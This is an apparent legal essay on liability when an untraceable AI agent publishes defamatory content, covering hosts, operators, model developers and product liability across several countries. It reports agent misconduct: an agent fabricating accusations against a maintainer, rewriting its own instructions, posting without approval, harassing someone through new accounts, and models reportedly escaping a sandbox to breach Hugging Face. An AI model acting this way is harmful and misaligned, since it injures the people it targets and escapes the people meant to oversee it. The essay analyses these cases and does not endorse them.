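A victim who cannot find the agent's operator can usually find the host, because the post's web address leads to the company that stores it. That company can delete the page in minutes and often has the money to pay damages. People who favour host liability argue that the host should have to act when the author cannot be found, because it let a stranger publish without proving who they were and may be the only party the victim can reach.

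American law rejects the argument almost entirely, while the European Union, England and Australia each accept part of it. The post about Shambaugh probably wasn't defamatory, so a hypothetical case is a better test of these laws. In it, an AI agent with an unknown operator puts a page on a free hosting service such as GitHub Pages. The page names a nurse and says that her hospital dismissed her for stealing morphine to feed an addiction. None of it is true. She sends the host a letter from the hospital confirming that she still works there and has a clean record, and asks it to remove the page.

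### Section 230 and the host that ignores a complaint

Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* explains that before the internet, the law distinguished carriers from publishers. A phone company was not liable for what callers said, but a newspaper was liable for what it printed. American courts held bookshops and newsstands liable only if they knew or had reason to know that something they sold was defamatory. Online services were hard to classify. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as a publisher, partly because it moderated its message boards. A company that deleted some bad posts therefore risked liability for the ones it missed.

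Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, break the law's main clause, (c)(1), into three questions. The host is immune if the answer to all three is yes.

- Is the defendant a "provider or user of an interactive computer service"? Courts read this phrase broadly and have applied it to web hosting companies.
- Does the claim treat the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of the information? A defamation claim does, because publication is one of its elements.
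- Did the information come from "another information content provider"? A host has no immunity for what it writes itself.

A separate clause, (c)(2), protects hosts that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. An American host can therefore delete the nurse's page or leave it up, with little legal risk either way.

In the leading case, too, nobody could identify the attacker. In 1995 someone advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing on an America Online (AOL) message board, and told buyers to phone "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement, but he received threatening calls. AOL removed the advertisement after he complained, but a similar one replaced it. He sued AOL for negligence and said its poor record-keeping had made it impossible to identify the author.

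Zeran argued that Section 230 ruled out liability only for publishers, so the bookshop rule should still apply once AOL knew about the advertisement. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It reasoned that a distributor is a kind of publisher, and that services would have an incentive to restrict speech if they became liable once notified. Other federal appeals courts have largely followed this ruling.

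The nurse's letter therefore does not make an American host liable, however convincing it is. Winning a judgment against the operator might not help her either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a removal order against the review site Yelp, even though the claimants had already won a default judgment against the reviewer. She would be in a stronger position if an employee of the host promised to remove the page and she relied on that promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit allowed such a claim because Yahoo's duty came from the promise, not from publishing.

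Some judges doubt that *Zeran* was right. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that Section 230 might leave distributor liability intact. The court that decided *Zeran* took a narrower view of publishing in 2022 but left the result for defamation in place. The Third Circuit went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), treating a platform's algorithmic recommendations as the platform's own speech. That ruling would not help the nurse, because a free host that simply serves a page at its address recommends nothing.

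### Who is the "other" provider when an agent writes the post?

The nurse's best textual argument concerns the third question. Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as a "person or entity" responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Ordinarily, that is whoever typed the post. If an AI agent wrote the page and no human read it, a court has to decide who the other provider was.

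An operator who installs an agent, gives it a character and accounts, and tells it to blog has some responsibility for what the blog contains, and in ordinary English that is enough to be responsible "in part." The host doesn't need to know the operator's name, just as AOL didn't need to know who had written the T-shirt advertisement. If the court accepts that an operator was responsible in part, the host is immune.

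The nurse's lawyer could answer that courts have read "responsible" more narrowly. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website counts as a developer of a user's post when it materially contributes to whatever is unlawful about that post. The Sixth Circuit has since added that merely encouraging such content is not enough. An operator who only told the agent to blog about coding contributed nothing to the lie about morphine, and so might not count as responsible for it.

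A weakness of this argument is that courts devised the test to decide when a website loses its own immunity by helping to develop a user's content, and the statute covers "creation" as well as "development". Applying the test to operators would also, perversely, weaken the host's immunity the less the operator had to do with the lie, even though the host had behaved in the same way.

**The model provider.** The company whose model generated the words may also be partly responsible. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) reports the view that Section 230 will be no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. If victims suing AI companies persuade courts that a model provider creates what its model writes, they would also strengthen the immunity of hosts such as GitHub, because the model provider would become the "other" provider.

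**The agent itself.** Reason also considers whether a chatbot could itself be an information content provider. If so, the host would be immune, and the nurse's only claim would be against software, which she cannot sue. Reason quotes Eugene Volokh's warning that immunity for an AI's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, rejects the idea that chatbots are autonomous actors. The Ninth Circuit has also described Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool. That case concerned a different statute, but the description makes it unlikely that courts will treat an agent as an "entity".

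Suppose the operator has abandoned the agent, the agent has rewritten its own instructions, and it runs on an open-weight model with no provider. If a court found that no person or organisation was even partly responsible for the post, there would be no "other" provider, and the statute, read literally, would give the host no immunity.

The host would reply that "another" excludes only the host's own content. The Ninth Circuit read the phrase in much the same way in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), saying that it sets apart cases in which the service is itself the content provider. The host has the better argument, because Congress wanted to protect services from liability for material they did not write. Also, somebody has to start an agent, so it is hard to imagine one for which no human has any responsibility.

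Even if the nurse won this point, she would still have to prove defamation, including fault, and the old bookshop rule would probably protect the host until it received her letter. The reading most favourable to her would therefore put an American host in roughly the position European hosts are already in.

The immunity in (c)(1) covers users as well as companies, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) California's Supreme Court applied it to an individual who had reposted someone else's article. If the nurse identified the operator, the operator could claim to be a user whose account had only carried a model provider's words. This defence fails if the operator was even partly responsible for the text. But if a court held the model provider solely responsible, the host and the operator could both be immune, and the nurse would have to sue the model provider.

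No court appears to have decided who the other provider is when an AI agent posts on someone else's website. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* argues that uncertainty about who is speaking undermines the statute, which depends on telling speakers apart from the services that carry them. Until an appeals court rules, a host can reasonably expect to win, and a victim's lawyer has good reason not to take the case on a contingency fee.

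### Repeal and reform in Congress

Several members of Congress want to narrow or abolish Section 230. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies immunity for content their systems generate. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz had blocked the bill by objecting to it, and that Hawley was still pressing for full repeal of Section 230. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal the section two years after the bill becomes law. Neither proposal appears to have become law by late 2026. When Schneier on Security's essay came out in June, experts still disagreed over whether Section 230 needed reform or was essential to the modern internet.

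Hawley's AI bill would not have helped the nurse against the host, because it targeted the companies that generate content. Fully repealing Section 230 would help her more, but it would not make hosts liable for everything they carry. As Brannon and Holmes point out, the First Amendment might still protect hosts from some claims, though probably fewer than Section 230 does. Defamation law would most likely return to the bookshop rule, under which her letter would matter.

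### A duty that starts with a complaint

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, exempts a host from liability for what its users store as long as it does not know that the content is illegal. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. The Act sets no general deadline and forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything that users post.

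Article 16 requires every hosting service, however small, to give people an electronic way to report illegal content. A report should give the content's exact web address, the reasons it is illegal, the sender's name and email address, and a statement that the sender believes the report is accurate. The host is treated as knowing about the illegal content if a careful host could see from the report that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

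The nurse's report would probably meet this standard, because the accusation is specific and the hospital's letter contradicts it. If the host then left the page up, it would lose its exemption, and she could sue it under the defamation law of the relevant member state. A report from Shambaugh might not have given the host legal knowledge, because a host could not easily tell whether the law prohibited saying that he acted out of insecurity.

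A question like the one about the "other" provider arises in Europe, because Article 6 covers information from a "recipient of the service", which the Act defines as a natural or legal person, and an AI agent is neither. But the answer matters much less there, since a host that ignores a good complaint loses its protection whoever wrote the post.

Hosts that do more than store pages may have less protection. In June 2026 the EU's top court ruled on a French driving app that relayed users' warnings about roadside police checks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026), a provider that uses an algorithm to decide whether, how and in what order to pass on users' information has control over that information and so loses the exemption. The case concerned the directive that preceded the DSA, but Sousa (2026), in *CJEU*, expects the ruling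 to influence how courts read the DSA.

A free host that serves the nurse's page to anyone who types its address should be safe from this ruling. According to the law firm De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, the ruling doesn't affect ordinary categorising and indexing. A social network that put the same page in thousands of feeds would be in a weaker position, even before anyone complained. This distinction seems sensible from the victim's point of view, because a page can do far more harm when a ranking algorithm spreads it.

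### *Russmedia* and checking who posts

In December 2025 the same court imposed a much heavier duty in a case about Publi24, a Romanian marketplace run by the company Russmedia. An unidentified person had posted an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data protection* (2025), a Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because Russmedia was only a host. A higher Romanian court then asked the EU court for guidance.

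The woman had sued partly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It places duties on any "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The EU court held that Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser were joint controllers, because Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and decided how to present them. The court also held that Russmedia could not avoid its GDPR duties by relying on the exemption for hosts.

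The court then set out those duties for advertisements containing sensitive data, which includes data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. Before publication, the marketplace must identify such advertisements, collect and verify the advertiser's identity, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse to publish unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying these advertisements.

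Under the ruling, an advertiser can stay anonymous to the public as long as the marketplace knows who they are, and the verification duty covers sensitive data only. But some of the court's reasoning would apply equally to a post containing ordinary personal data. In the judgment's text, published by europeanrights.eu, the court observes that joint controllers have to agree on who does what, which would be impossible if one could remain anonymous to the other.

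The nurse has a plausible argument under this ruling, because an accusation of addiction concerns her health. The court also said that false information about someone's sex life still counts as sensitive, and the same reasoning should apply to a false claim about a drug habit. If a free host had the same duties as Publi24, it would have to detect the page before publication, ask who was posting it, and refuse to publish it if the agent could not show that the nurse had agreed. The attack on Shambaugh contained little that was obviously sensitive, although a lawyer might argue that its claims about his attitude to AI reveal his beliefs.

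It is uncertain whether a free host has these duties. Russmedia's terms let it copy and modify users' content and transfer it to partners, which the court took as evidence that it used the content for its own purposes. GitHub's terms have traditionally been narrower, allowing it to store and display content as needed to run the service but not to sell it. But the law firm Linklaters thinks the court's reasoning could extend from advertisements to ordinary user posts, and that courts would probably apply it under the DSA too. Keller (2026), in *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts*, also sees little in the judgment that separates Publi24 from other platforms, since the site's terms were fairly standard and the court never relied on any special feature of advertisements.

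The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. One section covers the duties of online marketplaces for advertisements containing personal data. Its heading is limited to the type of business in *Russmedia*, but the guidelines cannot bind the courts that will decide how far that ruling extends.

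### England and Australia

In English law, the host's protection depends partly on whether the victim can identify the author. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator a defence if it shows that it did not post the statement. The host does not have to show that another person did, so the American puzzle does not arise. The claimant can defeat the defence by proving that she could not identify the poster well enough to sue, that she sent the host a notice of complaint, and that the host failed to follow the official procedure.

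That procedure, set out in regulations, gives the host 48 hours to forward the complaint to the poster. The poster then has five days to answer. To keep the statement online, the poster must give the host a full name and postal address, but may refuse to let the host pass these on. If the poster does not answer, the host has another 48 hours to remove the statement. If the host has no private electronic means of reaching the poster, it must remove the statement within 48 hours of the complaint.

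The procedure would take about nine days for the nurse's page if the host emailed the agent's account and got no reply. Silence is a realistic outcome, since The Register's reporter got no answer from the account's Gmail address in the matplotlib case. But the drafters assumed that a poster who did answer would be a person with something to lose. An agent with access to its mailbox could answer the complaint itself and invent a name and address. The host may ignore details that are obviously false, but it has no duty to verify plausible ones. It would then keep its defence while the page stayed up, and the nurse would need a court order to obtain the invented details.

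It is also unclear whether a free host is the "operator" of every site it stores. A court might decide that the account holder operates the blog and GitHub only supplies the space. Section 10 would then matter, because it stops an English court from hearing a defamation claim against anyone who was not the author, editor or publisher, unless suing one of those people is not "reasonably practicable". The nurse could meet that condition because the operator is untraceable. Uncertainty about who wrote the page therefore helps her in England, but in the United States the host is protected even when the author is unknown.

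She would still have to show that the host published the page. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal thought Google could arguably become a publisher of defamatory comments on its blogging service, Blogger, if it left them up for too long after a complaint, much like someone who leaves a libel on their noticeboard. The claim failed because any harm between the complaint and the removal was trivial. The nurse would also have to start her claim within one year of publication, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). The post found no UK judgment on AI-generated defamation as of November 2025.

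Australia's recent reforms are simpler. In 2021 its High Court held, in *Fairfax Media v Voller*, that news companies were publishers of readers' comments on their Facebook pages, even comments they didn't know about. Since July 2024, New South Wales has given an online intermediary a defence if it offers an accessible way to complain and takes reasonable steps to prevent access to the material within seven days of a written complaint. Other jurisdictions, including Victoria, have adopted the same model provisions. The defence doesn't depend on whether anyone can identify the poster.

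The nurse could therefore expect an Australian host to take the page down within a week or risk a claim. But the reforms exempt passive caching, conduit and storage services, whether or not they know about the material. A free host might argue that it only stores files. That argument is weaker if the host promotes users' pages or encourages people to publish them. Courts have had little time to settle what counts as passive storage.

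A judgment from any of these countries may be hard to enforce against an American company. Under the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal statute, American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment against an online service that Section 230 would have protected. The nurse would need a host that has assets abroad or that chooses to follow local law so it can keep operating there.

### What host liability would cost

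Defenders of immunity say the author of a libel should answer for it, not the host. The Cato Institute's *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* credits Section 230 with making America's online speech industry the most vibrant in the world, by holding users rather than services responsible for what users post. If an agent can't be traced, this principle leaves the nurse with nobody to sue. Its defenders have to argue that this loss is worth accepting to protect everyone else's posts from the effects of host liability.

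Their main concern is over-removal. A host may have to pay damages if it keeps a libel online, but it usually loses only a non-paying user if it deletes a true statement. The host also knows less than either party about whether the statement is true. Suppose the page had been right that a nurse was stealing morphine. She could have sent the same complaint with a forged hospital letter, and a cautious host would have deleted a warning that patients needed.

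There is some evidence that hosts remove too much. Most of it comes from copyright, where American law has long used a notice system. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom put a long out-of-copyright text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli on ten hosting services. Seven removed it after a complaint from an invented copyright holder. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample of more than 1,800 takedown requests drawn from over 100 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

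These findings show that false complaints are common and often succeed, but they do not give an error rate for defamation. The Dutch test was small and is more than twenty years old, and the larger study examined the quality of requests, many of them automated. Defamation complaints are rarer and harder for a host to judge than copyright complaints. This could make hosts either more careful or quicker to delete. The second seems more likely for a free service with no staff to investigate.

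AI agents could make the problem worse. An agent that can research a maintainer and write an attack on him can also write a convincing complaint about his blog and send it to every host of his work. Under Article 16, a complainant gives a name and an email address, and MJ Rathbun had both. A notice system meant to protect people from untraceable agents would therefore give those agents another way to harass them, unless hosts verified the identity of complainants as well as posters.

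Small hosts would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Engine, an American group that lobbies for start-ups, estimated in 2019 that getting a claim dismissed at the first stage costs $15,000 to $80,000. A large company can pay that, but a volunteer who runs a forum might close it after one threatening letter. A small site could at least manage a notice rule, because the owner can delete the page and avoid the dispute.

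Checking posts in advance is far more burdensome. Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible To Run A User-Generated* (2025) argues that *Russmedia* made it effectively impossible to run any website in the EU that hosts users' content. That is exaggerated if courts confine the ruling to marketplaces and sensitive data. But heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* illustrates how awkward the rule could be. A host may wait for a complaint before dealing with an insult, but if the same comment also mentions the victim's political views, the host would have to catch it before publication and check who wrote it. Keller points out that a host can find the worst posts only by examining all of them. She adds that doing so may give the host knowledge of other unlawful material, and so make it lose the exemption for that material too. Keller's earlier article, *In Russmedia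 Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026), warns that the ruling gives platforms a reason to remove far more lawful expression.

The objections are much stronger against advance checks than against a duty to act on a detailed complaint. They are also weaker if the host forwards the nurse's complaint and no person will defend the post, because deleting it then silences no one who has shown an interest in keeping it up. Some authors have good reasons to stay hidden even from the host, such as a colleague who fears dismissal, so the lack of a defence doesn't prove that a post is false. But it is a reasonable ground for removing a specific accusation of crime that the victim has answered with evidence.

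A duty of this kind would get the page about the nurse removed, but it would rarely get her any money, because a host that acts in time keeps its protection and owes her nothing. Removal also doesn't stop an agent that is still running from publishing the page again on another free service. Zeran faced the same difficulty when a second advertisement replaced the first, and an agent can repost faster than the person who typed those advertisements.

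## The view that the model developer should answer

The main argument for making model developers liable is that when nobody can find the operator, the company whose model wrote the words seems to be the nearest identifiable party with money, and the one best placed to prevent a repeat. A web host can only delete what the agent posted. The company that runs the model can close the agent's account, and an agent that depends on that model then stops working.

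For most commercial models, the developer is also the model provider. With open-weight models the two are often different.

HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, discusses the matplotlib case in *The bot that bit back* (2026). The article distinguishes content responsibility, which is responsibility for a particular harmful statement, from system responsibility, which is responsibility for creating or operating a system that can produce such statements. It suggests that system responsibility may suit cases in which no human decided what the agent would say.

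Defamation law mostly follows the first approach, since a claimant has to prove that a particular statement was false and that the defendant was at fault in publishing it. Product liability is closer to the second. But system responsibility can fall on operators as well as developers, because operators also run systems. HIIG accepts that several parties may share responsibility for a customised OpenClaw agent.

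### The chatbot cases

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won in May 2025, was a poor test of developer liability because the claimant had suffered so little harm. ChatGPT had given the journalist Frederick Riehl an invented claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the claim was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

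The Georgia court's reasoning on negligence matters more for future cases. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up random false statements about others. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake ChatGPT made, however careful the company was. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. A claimant who hires an expert might therefore do better. However, Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is so large that it helps set the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

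Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they cancelled because they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. It blames AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its search results, and sued Google in March 2025.

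According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River alleges that none of the sources Google cited contained the accusation. Wolf River says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the accusation was false, and it puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It appears to be a private figure, so it would need to prove only negligence. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. He did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone.

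The plaintiff in the third case, *Starbuck v. Google*, is a public figure. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record. He had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood but dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). On 24 July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the claim against Google (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026).

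The ruling's significance is limited because Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question. Delaware's test is also easier to meet than the federal one, since it requires only that a claimant could possibly succeed.

A court in Munich, Germany, went further in a preliminary ruling that held Google liable for AI Overviews that wrongly linked two publishers to scams, as Belanger (2026) reported in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says*. According to the magazine Security Management, the court also ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and held that the summaries had no free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them. Google said it would appeal.

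American claimants have had less success. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages in a defamation suit over a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The 2026 rulings on Wolf River and Starbuck allowed both claims to continue but awarded no damages.

### Starbuck's theory of actual malice

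As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove that the people at Google responsible for what its AI tools published acted with actual malice. No Google employee wrote or approved the 22 statements, so Starbuck relies mainly on what he had told the company beforehand.

Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they exchanged emails. In early February 2024 Google combined Bard with its newer product, Gemini, and later that month the employee wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck sent further complaints in July and August 2025, which Google's legal department received. The first of the 22 statements appeared two days after the second letter. By his account, people at Google knew that the system was inventing crimes about him and chose not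 to correct it.

Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers and not to the engineers responsible for the output. Adams declined to assume that the legal department had no role in policing what the AI tools published. She also distinguished *Walters*, in which nobody at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer would probably be false.

Starbuck's other main argument is much weaker. He says Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. But a chatbot generates descriptions of its own design the same way it generates everything else, and Starbuck's case is that this chatbot makes things up. The judge called the theory sensational but let it proceed because she could not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

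The argument from the letters will depend on what they said, which the judge did not know. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) suggests that a company might be liable if it knew that its software regularly produced a particular false statement and did nothing about it. Knowing that the software makes mistakes in general would probably not be enough. A letter saying "your AI says I was convicted of assault, and here is my clean record" would therefore help Starbuck far more than one saying "your AI keeps defaming me".

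### Section 230 and text that a model composes

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided. Henderson and colleagues argue that whether a model's output qualifies depends on how the system produces it. A system that only quotes existing web pages resembles a search engine, and in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) a federal appeals court held that Google was immune for the snippets beneath its search results. A model that composes new sentences generally creates the content itself, so its developer is unlikely to be immune.

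Many systems fall between the two, because they retrieve pages and then paraphrase them. The developer has a good claim to immunity if a false statement was already on one of those pages, but a poor one if it appears on none of them, as Wolf River alleges. Developers also often pay contractors to write example answers, then train a system on them to make it safer. Henderson and colleagues point out that this makes the developer look more like a company writing its own material, which could weaken its immunity.

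The false accusation against the nurse would be the model's own composition if nothing on the web had ever connected her with morphine. But if the operator had put the accusation in the agent's instruction file, the model would be repeating information from a user, and the provider could argue that the operator was the "other" provider. The MJ Rathbun post combined Shambaugh's past contributions, which came from GitHub, with the invented details he complained of, which apparently had no source.

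Courts have said little directly about whether Section 230 protects developers from liability for what their models generate. In the Starbuck case, Google's motion argued about damages, publication and actual malice, and did not rely on Section 230. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, though Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this was an early ruling that doesn't bind other courts. Academic opinion also leans against protection. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (July 2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discussed why the statute doesn't protect AI-generated content. Jess Miers had argued in 2023 that it should protect ChatGPT. No appeals court appears to have settled the question, but a developer that relied on Section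 230 alone would be taking a considerable risk.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Google displayed the statements about Wolf River and Starbuck in its own products, so both claimants knew whom to sue. An agent's blog post doesn't show which model wrote it, and the model behind the MJ Rathbun post is still not publicly known. The argument for developer liability depends on the developer being easier to find than the operator, but an injured person may have to identify the operator's account before they can identify the developer.

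The next difficulty is publication. As Henderson and colleagues explain, a chatbot's answer counts as published when someone other than the person it describes receives it. This happened when Riehl read what ChatGPT wrote about Walters. In the matplotlib case, if the operator's account is true, the provider sent the model's text to a program on the operator's machine, and that program, rather than the provider, put it on the web without anyone reading it first.

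A claimant could reply that American law also covers negligent communication, and that a company selling a model for use in agents should expect some of the model's text to go straight onto public websites. The argument is reasonable, but no court appears to have ruled on it. The claimant would find it easier than Starbuck to prove how many people saw a particular falsehood, because a blog post is the same for everyone and anybody can save a copy, while a chatbot may give each user a different answer.

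The operator's instructions also come between the developer and the harm. Henderson and colleagues imagine someone who finds an elaborate way around a model's safeguards, connects the model to social media and uses it to bully vulnerable people. A court might treat that person as a superseding cause, whose later conduct relieves the developer of responsibility. The more that person had altered the system, the stronger the developer's defence would be.

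MJ Rathbun's operator changed very little, and any developer should expect customers to write instructions like "Have strong opinions". So the developer would have a weaker defence here than in the bullying example. It could still argue that the operator chose to ignore the agent for days and let it publish without approval.

An agent that uses several models also creates a problem of proof. One model might research the nurse, a second might draft the accusation and a third might upload the page. The provider of the second model looks most responsible, but the nurse may be unable to show which provider that was. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the claimant, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he was not to blame. That rule would not help the nurse much, because it applies when every defendant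 was careless towards the claimant, and a company whose model had only uploaded a file might have done nothing wrong.

### The authors of free agent software

The agent software is easier to identify than the model, at least when the operator or the agent names it. Several of OpenClaw's design choices contributed to the matplotlib incident. The program wakes an agent on a schedule, can let it post without approval, and comes with a default instruction file that invites the agent to rewrite its own character.

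A victim could call the developer's choices negligent. California's AB 316 would stop both the developer and the operator from blaming the agent's autonomy. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but the disclaimer should not bind the victim, who never accepted the licence.

The case against the people who wrote the agent program would still be weak. They can say that they gave away a general tool, and that the operator decided what it should do and which accounts it could use. They might also claim immunity under Section 230, which covers some makers of software that gives people access to online services. Their claim to immunity would be stronger than a model developer's because they composed none of the post. Anyone can also copy and change the program, so it is hard to prove whose version was running.

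A claimant who wins might still collect no money. Henderson and colleagues expect claimants to pursue companies with assets, and contrast these with open-source software shared among individuals. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that sells a hosted version of an agent program would be a more realistic defendant than a volunteer who wrote part of it.

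### Suing over a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person sue over how a product works, without proving what anyone knew about a particular statement. Courts have traditionally refused to apply it to words and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims against a publisher by readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that courts had not applied product liability to pure speech, with the rare exception of aeronautical charts.

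*Garcia v. Character Technologies* weakened that barrier. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

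Claims about design can also avoid Section 230. In March 2026 a Minnesota judge let the state's case against TikTok continue because it concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm". *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes the judge as saying that the state was not seeking to hold TikTok liable for specific content.

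The nurse would struggle to make that distinction. She could argue that a safer model would not publish a criminal accusation against a private person without human approval. But her reputation is harmed only by people reading the accusation, so a court would probably treat her product liability claim as a defamation claim and apply the usual rules on fault. Product liability law also provides compensation mainly for physical injury and property damage.

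The maintainer who received 400 messages over a weekend has a better claim of this kind. Much of her distress came from the number of messages and the agent's use of new accounts. She could point to design changes, such as a limit on repeated contact with a stranger, that have little to do with what the messages said. She would still have to persuade a court to compensate distress without physical injury, which many states allow only in limited circumstances.

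Congress could remove some of these obstacles. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. As introduced, it counted reputational injury as a form of harm, so it would help the nurse far more than ordinary product law does. It does not appear to have become law as of late 2026.

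A lawsuit filed in California in April 2026 may show how courts treat people harmed by the output of a model they never used. An anonymous woman says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that the model let him write long, authoritative-looking documents faster than he otherwise could have. Like Shambaugh, she was the subject of the text and not the customer. But she knows who sent it, and he evidently meant to hurt her, so OpenAI can argue that he was the real cause of the harm.

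### When the developer is also the operator

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that three models took part. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

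In September a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court over the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit claims that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of rogue agents it knew were operating without proper safeguards. If the nonprofit can prove that knowledge, it avoids the main weakness in the case against MJ Rathbun's operator, who says they learned of that agent's attack only afterwards.

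The suit against OpenAI may help establish how a careful company runs agents, but it won't decide whether a developer is liable for a customer's agent. OpenAI developed the models and was running them itself, so no unknown operator was involved. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

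### The developers' reply

Developers say they don't control what customers do with their models. When Starbuck sued Google, a company spokesman said a sufficiently creative user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. The argument is stronger for agents, because the operator also chooses the accounts, the schedule and the amount of supervision. It is strongest for the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot see how anyone uses the files or take them back. A provider that hosts the model has more control than this argument suggests, since it processes every request and can suspend the account.

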